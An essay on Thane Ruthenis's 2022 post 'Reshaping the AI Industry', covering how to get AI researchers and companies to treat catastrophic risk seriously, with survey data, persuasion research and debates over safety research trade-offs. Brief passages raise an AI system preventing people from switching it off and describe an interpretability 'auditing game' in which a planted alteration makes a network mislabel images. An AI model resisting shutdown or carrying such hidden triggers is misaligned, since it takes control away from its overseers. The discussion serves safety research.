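# Thane Ruthenis's "Reshaping the AI Industry" (2022): proposals for changing how AI researchers and companies treat AI risk

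## The 2022 post and its case for changing the AI industry

Thane Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* is a long post about how to make the people who build AI take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Ruthenis published it on 29 May 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Much of the worry on the forum is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people at most intellectual tasks, and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Ruthenis saw plenty of technical work on alignment but very little work on the industry itself. Ruthenis thought a small community might fail to solve alignment in time, and conceded that changing the industry might also be impossible, but wrote that it "seems less impossible".

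The post opens by describing the incentives of machine-learning researchers, who build programs by training them on data. They advance by publishing papers, and a paper succeeds mainly by improving some measure of performance. Few of them work on safety, and they publish most of their results, which anyone can then build on. Ruthenis called this "an almost-optimal engine of apocalypse", but reasoned that because hardly anyone in the field wants to end the world, there must be some stable arrangement in which researchers' actions match their intentions. That conclusion is too quick, because people can share a goal and have no way to reach it, for instance when any laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. The case for the post's proposals depends on whether anyone can get from the present arrangement to the better one.

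### The mood of spring 2022

Ruthenis wrote of "increasing amounts of alarm and doom-saying" on the forum without attributing it to any one author. Much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and that by then researched alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had written that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI quoted this in its 2024 strategy update, where it also said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

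In April 2022 Yudkowsky went further, in a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant the pessimism seriously. A reply on the forum, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised his argument as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan for it; the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think in terms of dying with dignity. The reply accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but called the slogan "demotivating and depressing".

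Log odds are the reason Yudkowsky did not recommend giving up. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, a rise from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06. Someone who measures progress in bits can therefore find a project worthwhile even if the chance of survival remains tiny.

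Yudkowsky also denied that the trouble was mainly social or political. He argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the leading AI laboratories, understood the danger and held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Ruthenis would argue nearly the opposite in May.

*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, which appeared on the forum within days of Yudkowsky's post, drew a different lesson from the same pessimism. Its author listed four approaches with a small chance of working: persuade a large part of the field to work on safety, solve alignment, look for a simple specification of human values, or get countries to agree to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. The author asked why MIRI, if it was 99% sure that the approach it knew best would fail, was not telling everyone else to try another. The author also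 quoted a challenge to would-be policy campaigners, that they should win a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) before attempting the harder case of AI. The author replied that there was no time for that, and that nobody had asked alignment researchers to finish the easy problems before starting on the hard ones.

One commenter defended MIRI, saying its staff had considered a ban or a slowdown and judged it practically impossible because the world cannot even stop gain-of-function research. The commenter added that MIRI's public gloom was meant to provoke new plans. Another commenter reasonably replied that MIRI should then publish its reasons in detail, since readers cannot tell from one-line dismissals whether a plan is doomed or only flawed.

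The first of those four approaches is roughly the one that Ruthenis took up. Not everybody on LessWrong shared the premise, though. Koen Holtman, commenting on Ruthenis's post, called this degree of pessimism a minority opinion even there, and was personally pleased with the pace of alignment research. (Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the pessimistic case, "AGI Ruin", came out in June, after Ruthenis had posted.)

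### Three reasons to change the industry

Ruthenis's first reason is that a solution to alignment does no good unless people use it. If someone found a working method tomorrow that raised the computing power needed to train a model by 10%, developers might ignore it, or they might promise to adopt it as soon as their models looked dangerous and then misjudge the moment. A working solution would presumably give safety advocates more credibility than prophecies do, but Ruthenis was not sure even of that, and thought it fairly likely that no clean solution would arrive at all. Deep learning, the technique of many-layered neural networks behind modern AI, advances mostly by tinkering. Safety measures may likewise be rough fixes that improve the odds and need retuning for every new design. If no clear alarm sounds before a model becomes dangerous, researchers would have to build these fixes into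 every sufficiently large model they run, which they will not do reliably if they think the danger is imaginary.

This argument doesn't depend on any particular estimate of how likely doom is. It works even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, as long as companies have to give something up to use the solution. It is weaker only where a safety method also makes the product better, because then companies have their own reasons to adopt it.

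The second reason is that safety research has room to grow. *Reshaping the AI Industry* puts the ratio of safety research to other AI research at 1:49. If the researchers behind the other 49 parts each spent 2% of their time on alignment, they would add 0.98 parts (49 × 0.02) to the existing 1, nearly doubling the hours spent on the problem. Ruthenis did not claim that progress would double as well. The field has no agreed methods or even agreed questions, so much of the extra effort would be undirected, but with more people searching, someone is more likely to find something.

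The ratio is poorly supported. Ruthenis did not explain who had counted what, the figure's origin is untraced, and the argument depends on the figure being "even remotely correct". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. That ratio, about 1 to 56, is close to Ruthenis's figure, although the 400 include staff who do no research.

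Universities are harder to count. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* the estimate is 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. A ratio of 1:49 would make some 1,700 to 2,100 of them safety researchers, and whether that is too many or too few depends on what counts as safety. The author of that estimate proposed a formula for the relevant share of academic work:

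SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work on capabilities (making systems more powerful or useful) and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. SL multiplies both terms, so doubling it doubles the estimated size of the field. Ruthenis admitted that none of the values is obvious.

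Ruthenis's point holds even if the ratio is far off, as long as it is still lopsided. At 1:20, the same 2% would add 0.4 to the existing 1, and at 1:200 it would add 4.

Interest in safety research has grown since the post. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the field gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments. It also reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. For newcomers, the shortage seems to be of places rather than willing people. This growth differs from the kind in Ruthenis's calculation, in which established researchers each give up a small part of their week.

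Ruthenis considered whether more safety research could speed up AI capabilities, and thought it unlikely, though possible, that an hour of alignment work would advance capabilities more than an hour of capabilities work. In that case, Ruthenis argued, the remedy would be tighter secrecy, which would be a serious complication but not a reason to keep the field small.

The third reason is delay, since every hour or dollar that moves to alignment is one that capabilities research does not get. The 2% shift that nearly doubles safety work would hardly slow capabilities research, which would fall only from 49 parts to 48.02. Ruthenis argued that a larger delay is possible because the field is so concentrated. The best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median, a few corporations fund most of the progress, and a few companies and states control most of the compute. Doubling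 the time until AGI might therefore take "just a few people".

Yudkowsky's point about Facebook has some force here, since a rival can replace whoever stops. But it still allows for a year's delay, and Ruthenis valued delay for its own sake, because each extra day is one when someone might solve alignment and everyone is still alive.

### Five kinds of intervention and how to combine them

Ruthenis sorted the possible measures into five types:

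- direct appeals to "insiders", meaning AI researchers and the heads of laboratories
- sideways appeals to the same people, through pay, careers or more interesting work
- appeals to "outsiders", meaning the public and governments
- safety research that suits the industry's present tastes
- changes to those tastes and to academic incentives

"Reshaping the AI Industry" recommends pursuing several types of measure at once and keeping as many future options open as possible, advice Ruthenis credited to the Pragmatic AI Safety series of posts. An advanced AI system depends on a supply of researchers, money, compute, research projects and reputation. Ruthenis thought that controlling any one of these would be enough to make the system's arrival safe, but nobody can tell in advance which will be easiest to control. The measures also reinforce one another. Public pressure on laboratories makes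 safety-related research more attractive to them, and an attractive research topic makes it easier to recruit researchers.

A central body could in principle track every option and direct people to the best ones, and Ruthenis volunteered to run one. But it would be hard to set up and would give the movement a single point of failure. Ruthenis hoped that separate groups could come close to the same result by following a few rules. They should watch for openings created by events and prefer projects that create more openings. Each group should do what it is unusually well placed to do, partly so that they don't all pursue the same plan. They should be ambitious, because a few large successes in this kind of work tend to outweigh many failures. They should also look for a reframing of the problem that gets 80% of the effect for 20% of the effort, and remember that a 1% change in something that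 affects the whole industry is enormous.

Under the rule about ambition, long shots make sense only if nothing is at stake except the plan itself. Ruthenis noted that this condition holds for spreading concern about AI and emphatically does not hold for building AI. It is doubtful how far it holds even for spreading concern. A venture capitalist can accept nine failed companies because they do little harm to the tenth, but by Ruthenis's own account, failed attempts at persuasion make the next attempt harder. A successful appeal to governments may also sour relations with the researchers whom another group is trying to win over. Ruthenis suggested trying risky projects on a small scale first and ruled out lying and manipulation altogether, but these measures don't remove the difficulty because, without a coordinator, the group that takes a gamble is often not the group harmed by it.

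### The claim that industry concern is "necessary and sufficient"

Near the end of the post, Ruthenis wrote of being "a bit baffled" that field-building, the work of drawing people and institutions into AI safety, had not been the community's main focus all along. A commenter, dkirmani, suggested that technical people are the most likely to be convinced by the argument about AI risk, but they then do what they are good at, writing software and proofs, and leave the organising to others. In dkirmani's account, people with a talent for organising are much less likely to have been convinced, so hardly anyone does it. This is a guess about motives, though another commenter, lc, was confident it was correct.

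Readers generally received the post warmly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who disliked many of the forum's recent conversations, called this one "substantially better in an actually productive way" and offered to help anyone with a good concrete idea find support and funding.

Ruthenis argued that even if many researchers switched to alignment, the multi-billion-dollar AI industry would carry on as before. Reform therefore had to target the incentives that keep the industry going regardless of who works there. Ruthenis concluded that getting the industry to take AI risk seriously is "a necessary and sufficient condition for survival", while solving alignment alone is neither.

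John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed both halves. He argued that industry concern is not sufficient, because somebody still has to solve the technical problem before anyone can use advanced AI safely. A concerned industry would only allow more time to solve it, and that time would be limited because computing power keeps getting cheaper and published ideas keep accumulating, so that "sooner or later some hacker would build an unsafe AI in their basement".

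Wentworth also argued that changing the industry might not be necessary, as long as the people working on alignment are ahead in capabilities. In 2022 they were neither ahead nor close to solving alignment, but he expected both to happen together, because he doubted that anyone could learn to align a general intelligence robustly without also learning to build one efficiently. Ruthenis also thought that alignment and capabilities are strongly correlated, and Wentworth used that view to argue against Ruthenis's conclusion. If Wentworth is right, the rest of the industry wins the race mainly in cases where the alignment researchers would have failed anyway.

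Ruthenis replied to the first objection that the two of them meant different things by "we". Humanity would still have to solve alignment, but the existing AI safety community could in theory leave the job to a much larger industry that now cared about it. This makes the claim easier to defend by narrowing it from "sufficient for survival" to something like "sufficient for this small group to have done its part". Whether the industry would find a solution in time remains open.

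Ruthenis had a better answer to the second objection. Ruthenis argued that progress on alignment brings progress on capabilities, but progress on capabilities need not bring much progress on alignment, or there would be no alignment problem. A laboratory that ignores alignment can therefore move faster, at least up to a point. Perhaps nobody can advance beyond that point without understanding alignment, but it may lie above the level at which a system can kill everyone. If it does, Wentworth's careful researchers will reach that level second, and the industry's attitude matters after all. Neither Ruthenis nor Wentworth had evidence about where the point lies.

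In the same thread, a commenter called aog asked Wentworth whether preventing catastrophe requires a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action after which nobody will build an unaligned AI. Wentworth said that it does by definition, but warned that such an act might look nothing like the examples people usually have in mind. The usual example is to "burn all the GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. The commenter also asked whether gentler measures could qualify, such as publishing alignment techniques or agreeing on safety standards with industry groups.

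Another commenter, Kenoubi, argued that papers and standards would not stop a person in a garage who reads no papers and belongs to no industry group. Stopping that person would require restricting access to computing power, restricting knowledge of the techniques, persuading every hobbyist, or watching everyone and stepping in when necessary. An aligned superintelligence could do the last, and Kenoubi guessed that it would.

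This argument depends heavily on whether someone could build a dangerous system in a garage, as Wentworth's did on whether someone could build one in a basement. If one unaligned system anywhere is enough for disaster, and anyone can build it, then reforming the industry can only delay disaster. If building such a system takes the resources of a large company, then reforming a few large companies covers most of the danger for as long as that stays true. Ruthenis notes that a few companies and states control most of the world's compute, which supports the second possibility in the near term. Wentworth's point about falling prices supports the first for later on.

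The talk of surveillance led aog to a different conclusion. He or she granted that soft methods could constrain governments and corporations but would leave loopholes for bad actors. Even so, aog thought a world controlled by a few all-powerful people would be so terrible that other paths to safety were worth the gamble. Anyone who did have such a plan, aog also thought, should publish it and let others criticise it.

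## Winning over researchers and lab leaders

Ruthenis distinguished persuasion, or using new information and arguments to try to change what someone believes, from framing, or trying to change how much weight they give to what they already believe. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is two centuries away needs persuasion. Framing may work on someone who accepts the danger but gives priority to nearer concerns, such as a conference deadline.

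*Reshaping the AI Industry* argues that persuasion suits newcomers but hardly works on people who know the subject well, whereas framing works better the more the listener knows. Persuasion is also most promising the first time, because even a failed attempt teaches the listener something about the subject and makes them harder to persuade later. Ruthenis assumed that researchers and managers in the industry had "undoubtedly heard about AI risk already" and rejected the argument, and that they were more likely to give safety too low a priority than to be ignorant of it. Ruthenis therefore recommended presenting the risk in a new light rather than repeating what they already knew.

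### Where the rule comes from

Ruthenis took the rule from *Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion* (Harris, 2021), a literature review for the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to extend moral concern to more beings. The review offers reasonable support for the half about persuasion. According to a psychology textbook on attitudes that Harris cites, a high level of knowledge "may reduce yielding to the message", and political advertising works best on people who have heard little about the candidates or issues.

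The half about framing is based on a single experiment. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Nelson and two colleagues found that changing the frame had more effect on people who knew the arguments around an issue well. Harris concluded from this only that reframing might work where persuasion has failed, and vice versa, whereas Ruthenis makes a much firmer claim.

The effects are also small on average. Harris cites a summary of 149 meta-analyses of human communication with a mean correlation of *r* = 0.21, and a meta-analysis of advertising research with *r* = 0.19 for persuasion. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with the message, about 4% in both cases. For framing, Harris cites a meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices with *d* = 0.31, which means that the averages of the two groups differed by 0.31 of a standard deviation. For two groups of equal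 size,

*r* ≈ *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

so this framing effect corresponds to an *r* of about 0.15. A re-analysis that corrected for publication bias put *d* at 0.52, or an *r* of about 0.25. The averages therefore don't settle which method is stronger.

These findings are hard to extend to the head of an AI lab, because most of the research concerns the general public or consumers. Harris also warns that many of the studies used short messages in artificial settings. The 136 papers mostly compared different descriptions of identical options, such as lives saved and lives lost, which is very different from persuading an engineer that safety is part of good engineering. Research on political framing is a closer match, and the meta-analysis *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) found that such framing has an effect, but a limited one. Much of the change also fades, whatever the method. One-third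 to two-thirds of the attitude change from a single message remains after four to six weeks.

The review's closest evidence on whether a failed attempt spoils the next one is about "inoculation", in which people who see weak arguments for a position refuted become harder to win over to it later. A researcher who met AI risk through a bad argument and a good rebuttal may be in that situation. But Harris also cites research in which repeating a message strengthened whatever change the first exposure had achieved. Together these findings give a reason to avoid a poor first attempt, but little reason to avoid a second attempt.

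### Whether AI researchers are newcomers or experts

In Nelson's experiment, the knowledge that mattered was of the arguments around an issue. An expert at training neural networks can be new to the argument that they are dangerous, and for such a person the rule leads to opposite advice depending on which kind of expertise counts.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found many such researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. A third of them had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. So Ruthenis's "undoubtedly" was too strong, at least for the details of the argument.

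The respondents who knew least about safety research also worried least. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlations are weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and worry may lead people to read about safety just as easily as reading about it leads them to worry. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, so they must account for part of the pattern.

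If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good text should help. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- as a control, a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

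Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was not significant and was similar for every text. This fits Ruthenis's 2025 verdict that researchers have made up their minds. But the test is weak because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed an effect of the size Harris reports.

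*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some support to the rule. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI development, if largely unimpeded, will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They also rated how much they had already heard about the argument.

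| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The trend across the four groups is clear, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time.

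There are other reasons for caution. The speaker co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and people who had just heard an hour of discussion about extinction may have felt some pressure to raise their answers. The audience was also friendly, with a median estimate of 50% before anyone spoke. The experts may have kept to their estimates because they had already heard the arguments, rather than because they resisted them. Nobody at Harvard tested a change of frame, so the half of the rule that Ruthenis most needed for researchers still depends on the 1997 experiment.

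### Direct appeals

To appeal to someone directly, Ruthenis suggests first finding out why that person is unconvinced, then learning which terms they respect and which put them off, and translating the argument accordingly. Talk of imminent AGI or of superintelligences taking over the world was a faux pas among AI researchers in 2022, and Ruthenis thought most of the arguments worked well without those words. Some evidence supports this advice. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and, according to Field, observed that machine-learning researchers prefer technical, less philosophical material by other machine-learning researchers. Field's participants likewise rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four readings.

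Ruthenis recommended replacing debate with "double crux", in which two people look for a belief that they disagree about and that would change either one's mind on the main question. Suppose an engineer dismisses the danger because she thinks developers can always switch a system off, and the advocate admits that a reliable off switch would remove most of the worry. They can then discuss whether a capable system might prevent people from using the switch, rather than argue about extinction. Ruthenis also warned against treating the other person as an enemy, which rarely persuades anyone and can prevent the two from working together later.

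This procedure doesn't fit well with the rule that persuasion fails with experts, because finding the belief behind a disagreement and then arguing about it is persuasion in Ruthenis's own sense. I suspect the procedure is the better guide, given how many of Field's experts had barely encountered the argument.

In the comments on *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Koen Holtman advised against trying to convince researchers that an AI apocalypse is nearly inevitable. Holtman thought it more useful to argue that long-term AI risks need more work, which people in the industry can accept even if they disagree with Yudkowsky about everything else. Persuading them to change careers is a separate problem. Most won't, and Holtman called it "a losing strategy" to pursue both aims at once by making people deeply afraid.

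Later surveys support Holtman's view. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Holtman's framing could persuade this group, while predictions of doom would alienate them.

Few AI researchers worry most about existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to a survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

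However, researchers may also worry about risks other than the one that concerns them most. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at major AI conferences and journals, asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The group's 2022 survey had the same median. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. Still, a researcher who puts the chance at 5% has good reason to want more safety work, even without believing that doom is nearly certain. These answers predate the rapid progress of the last two years, so opinion may have changed since.

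Another commenter, Portia, thought that advocates should spend more time among AI researchers, through visits, internships, joint projects and conferences. Advocates would learn what researchers care about and show that they could meet the field's standards. Portia also suggested starting from problems researchers already have, such as stopping a model from giving malicious advice or reproducing racism. This approach is slow, but Harris reports general agreement that personal contact influences people more than mass communication does, and that listeners respond better to someone they find credible, likeable and similar to themselves.

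### Broad campaigns and targeted efforts

Direct appeals can address the whole industry, to remove the stigma from AI safety, or target a few leading researchers and executives. At the extreme, a project might look for arguments that would convince one very important person. Ruthenis preferred targeted appeals because a small minority of researchers produces much of the progress, and winning over the leadership of DeepMind and OpenAI would have an outsized effect. A targeted effort also has a short-term goal, so its organisers can tell whether it worked and, if it didn't, quickly try something else. In an April 2022 LessWrong post, lc had called for more serious activism to get AI researchers to stop, and Ruthenis fully agreed.

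Ruthenis saw one weakness in targeting leaders, since they may not lead for long. Most top researchers in older, rule-based AI lost their positions when machine learning took over. Ruthenis did not expect this to matter much, because leaders' views should quickly spread to the rest of the field and outlast their time in charge.

A more serious difficulty is that, by Ruthenis's own rule, a failed attempt at persuasion makes the next one harder, so nobody can experiment freely on a handful of irreplaceable people. They also probably know the arguments well and have a lot invested in their work, which makes them harder to persuade. Harris found mixed evidence for targeting opinion leaders in general. One theory holds that a small number of them pass ideas on to everyone else, but some research suggests that it can be cheaper to ignore them and talk to whoever is easiest to convince. The case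 for targeting leaders is stronger than usual in AI, because they decide what their companies build as well as influencing opinion.

### Sideways appeals

People also choose jobs for good pay, advancement, respect, interesting colleagues or the freedom to set their own agenda. Ruthenis thought safety advocates neglected these self-interested motives because appealing to them felt underhand, and proposed that advocates be open about why they were offering these things.

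The offer had several attractions in 2022. The field was uncrowded, so a newcomer had a better chance of making a major contribution. Funding was available, and some people might earn more than in their current jobs. Researchers could make significant progress without vast amounts of computing power, and those who preferred mathematics to mainstream machine learning could find work that suited them.

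Ruthenis did not expect this to move the top researchers, who presumably have most of these things already. It might attract people just entering the field, perhaps in large numbers. It would also help with direct appeals, because people asked to give up a line of research will want to know what to do instead. Ruthenis guessed, without data, that making entry 10% easier might double the number of entrants.

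Some comments cast doubt on the offer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that practical alignment techniques need human subjects and a decent amount of computing power, which had perhaps been out of reach until recently. An anonymous commenter pointed out that doctoral students need to publish quickly. A machine learning student with no paper at a top conference by the second or third year may face an awkward talk about their future. The commenter knew of no safety topic that could reliably take someone from nothing to a paper within a year, so working on safety was a career risk for such a student regardless of the pay.

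The commenter romeostevensit asked where the money was, arguing that people who want more safety research should be willing to pay for it, including the 90% that turns out to be worthless, as other industries do. lc replied that safety is a coordination problem. A company that pioneers a new capability can keep some of the profit, whereas the benefit of a safer world goes to everyone, including rivals who paid nothing. This explains why companies tend to underpay for safety research, but it doesn't excuse donors who say they want more of it. Places at programmes such as MATS are now scarce, so funding more places and jobs may help more than recruiting more people.

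### What lab leaders did after agreeing

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As Kestin and Soares recount, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders Ruthenis most wanted to convince had now publicly agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction, but their companies went on building more powerful models.

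One explanation is that signing was easy, because the statement named a priority and committed nobody to any action. Another is that the leaders meant it but saw no point in stopping alone, since a rival would carry on. A leader may also believe the technology is safest in their own company's hands. The first explanation is a reason to persuade the signers further or to be sceptical of them. If the second is right, persuading the same people further would change very little.

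Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the same statement, instead launched LawZero in 2025, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. People who endorsed the same sentence about extinction have acted on it in very different ways. Holtman's distinction between agreeing about the risk and changing one's career seems to apply to executives as much as to engineers. Their choices also depend on how they expect their rivals to act and how much good they think they can do from inside.

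## Making safety research attractive to the industry

Besides sideways appeals, which offer researchers a better job, Ruthenis considered changing the research itself so that people could work on alignment without leaving their current careers. *Reshaping the AI Industry* describes the industry as neither for nor against alignment. The industry's researchers and managers want success that is easy to measure, problems that split into clear parts, and profit or funding.

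Alignment research offered none of this in 2022. Progress was hard to measure, the problem didn't break into pieces that people could solve separately, and results didn't make models more powerful or easier to sell. Ruthenis admitted that it is difficult to put alignment into a "digestible" form, but thought some parts might be easier to convert than others. If one of these proved useful enough, companies would build it into every major model for their own reasons.

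John Schulman thought machine-learning researchers greatly underrated practical alignment methods, even if one ignored extinction and asked only whether the work was useful and interesting. He meant methods for improving human supervision of AI, such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge. He blamed the need for human subjects and computing power, poor marketing to the field, and a lack of benchmarks and datasets. Safety researchers could improve the marketing and build the benchmarks themselves at fairly low cost.

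Benchmarks matter a lot to doctoral students, who do most academic research. The anonymous commenter who said that students need a paper within about a year also said that they manage the risk of not having one by choosing a topic with several possible follow-ups and starting a few projects, expecting at least one to succeed in time. If three independent projects each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. A student who spends the same years on one deep question about alignment can't spread the risk this way.

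The "auditing game" is an example of a safety problem in the right form. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), Olah used it to measure the progress of an interpretability team he then led at OpenAI. One researcher secretly alters a neural network, perhaps so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must identify the alteration using tools that examine the network's internal workings, without looking at its mistakes. Success is easy to judge, and each new kind of alteration is a separate problem. Olah hoped that skill at this game would help researchers find real alignment problems, which nobody has planted and which may look quite different.

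### How much capabilities progress to accept

Safety research that companies want will often also make AI more powerful. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who wrote the Pragmatic AI Safety series, agreed with Ruthenis that safety work should follow the habits of machine learning research, with measurable goals and small sub-problems. But they wanted researchers to minimise "capabilities externalities", the general AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect, and to show with measurements that they had.

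Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated the test with image recognition. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, meaning images unlike those they trained on. A researcher can therefore report progress on a safety measure just by building a better classifier. If the trend held, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that improve anomaly detection at a given level of classification accuracy.

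They were mainly concerned that if thousands of researchers join the field and their safety work also speeds up capabilities, recruiting them may bring dangerous systems sooner. The rule also seemed easy to follow, since they counted more than a dozen lines of research that met it. For example, work on making models resist deliberately misleading inputs had hardly ever raised accuracy on ordinary ones. They also proposed splitting goals that mix safety and capabilities into parts. Truthfulness requires a model to have correct beliefs, express the right degree of confidence and report its beliefs honestly, and they counted only the first as a general capability.

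Ruthenis proposed comparing a project with what the same researcher would otherwise do. Let *c*₀ be the capabilities progress that someone makes per hour now, *c*₁ the capabilities progress per hour on a new project, and *a* the alignment progress per hour on that project. Hendrycks and Woodside want *c*₁ close to zero. Ruthenis requires only that

*c*₁ ≤ *c*₀ and *a* > 0

Suppose an engineer moves from work that produces 10 units of capabilities progress per hour to work that produces 9 units of capabilities and 1 of alignment. The move passes Ruthenis's test but fails the other, even though it slows capabilities and speeds up alignment.

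Ruthenis's test is clearly better for that engineer. But the two rules give nearly the same answer for someone who would otherwise do no capabilities research, such as a mathematician recruited from another field or a specialist already working on safety, because *c*₀ is close to zero. Ruthenis had other reasons for not restricting specialists. There are so few of them that any capabilities progress they make is a "rounding error" beside the industry's, and alignment is hard enough without another constraint. Ruthenis also thought safety and capabilities progress go together, since a model that behaves wildly in unfamiliar situations is both dangerous and ineffective.

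Ruthenis went further and said the ideal research direction would have slightly higher returns on capabilities than ordinary research, because it would attract more people. Such a direction fails Ruthenis's own test, but it can still be worthwhile if the gain in alignment is large enough. Judging that requires estimating how much alignment progress is worth a given loss of time.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, argued for making exactly this estimate. He proposed judging research by

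safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

where *X* is the price one puts on acceleration. He would take 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capabilities over 1 unit of safety with none, which is the right choice whenever *X* is below 9. He also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities altogether, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. A defender of the stricter rule replied that people under competitive pressure are poor judges of such trade-offs, and will tend to find reasons why their capabilities work is good for safety. This is a good argument for measuring externalities, but not for requiring that they be near zero.

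### What a 5% contribution would add

Ruthenis argued that even inefficient alignment research would help if enough people did it. If "a significant fraction" of AI researchers advanced alignment at 5% of a specialist's rate, total progress might double or triple. With 49 other researchers for every specialist, the ratio Ruthenis assumed, a share *f* of them would add

49 × 0.05 × *f* = 2.45*f*

to the specialist's 1. Doubling progress requires 2.45*f* = 1, or about 41% of the field. Tripling it requires 2.45*f* = 2, or about 82%. The first figure would be an extraordinary success for any new research topic, and the second is hardly "a fraction" in the ordinary sense. Even if everyone took part, progress would rise to only 3.45 times its present level.

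The result also depends heavily on the ratio of other researchers to specialists, which is uncertain. If there are 20 per specialist, all of them would have to join to double progress, but if there are 200, a tenth would be enough. The proposal therefore becomes less powerful as the share of specialists grows. The calculation also assumes that twenty people working at 5% can replace one specialist, which is plausible for cataloguing the parts of a neural network but not for a problem that needs one rare insight.

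### Changing the research culture

Ruthenis's other idea was to change what researchers value in the first place. The industry's tastes are partly arbitrary, so a new piece of common knowledge, something that everyone knows and knows that others know, might shift them. Ruthenis wanted a fact with three properties:

- it is true
- it could easily become part of the accepted wisdom of the industry or of academia
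- once it did, incentives would move towards safety or away from capabilities

Researchers had heard the claim that powerful unaligned AI would end the world and that aligning it is hard, but they had not accepted it, so it fails the second condition. Ruthenis considered two ways around this problem.

Olah started from the narrower fact that researchers do not understand the models they build. In 2019 they regarded this as normal. Olah compared them to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood and see no particular reason to worry about a bigger one. Once those people have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis. Similarly, if understanding part of a model became normal, the part that nobody understood might start to alarm researchers.

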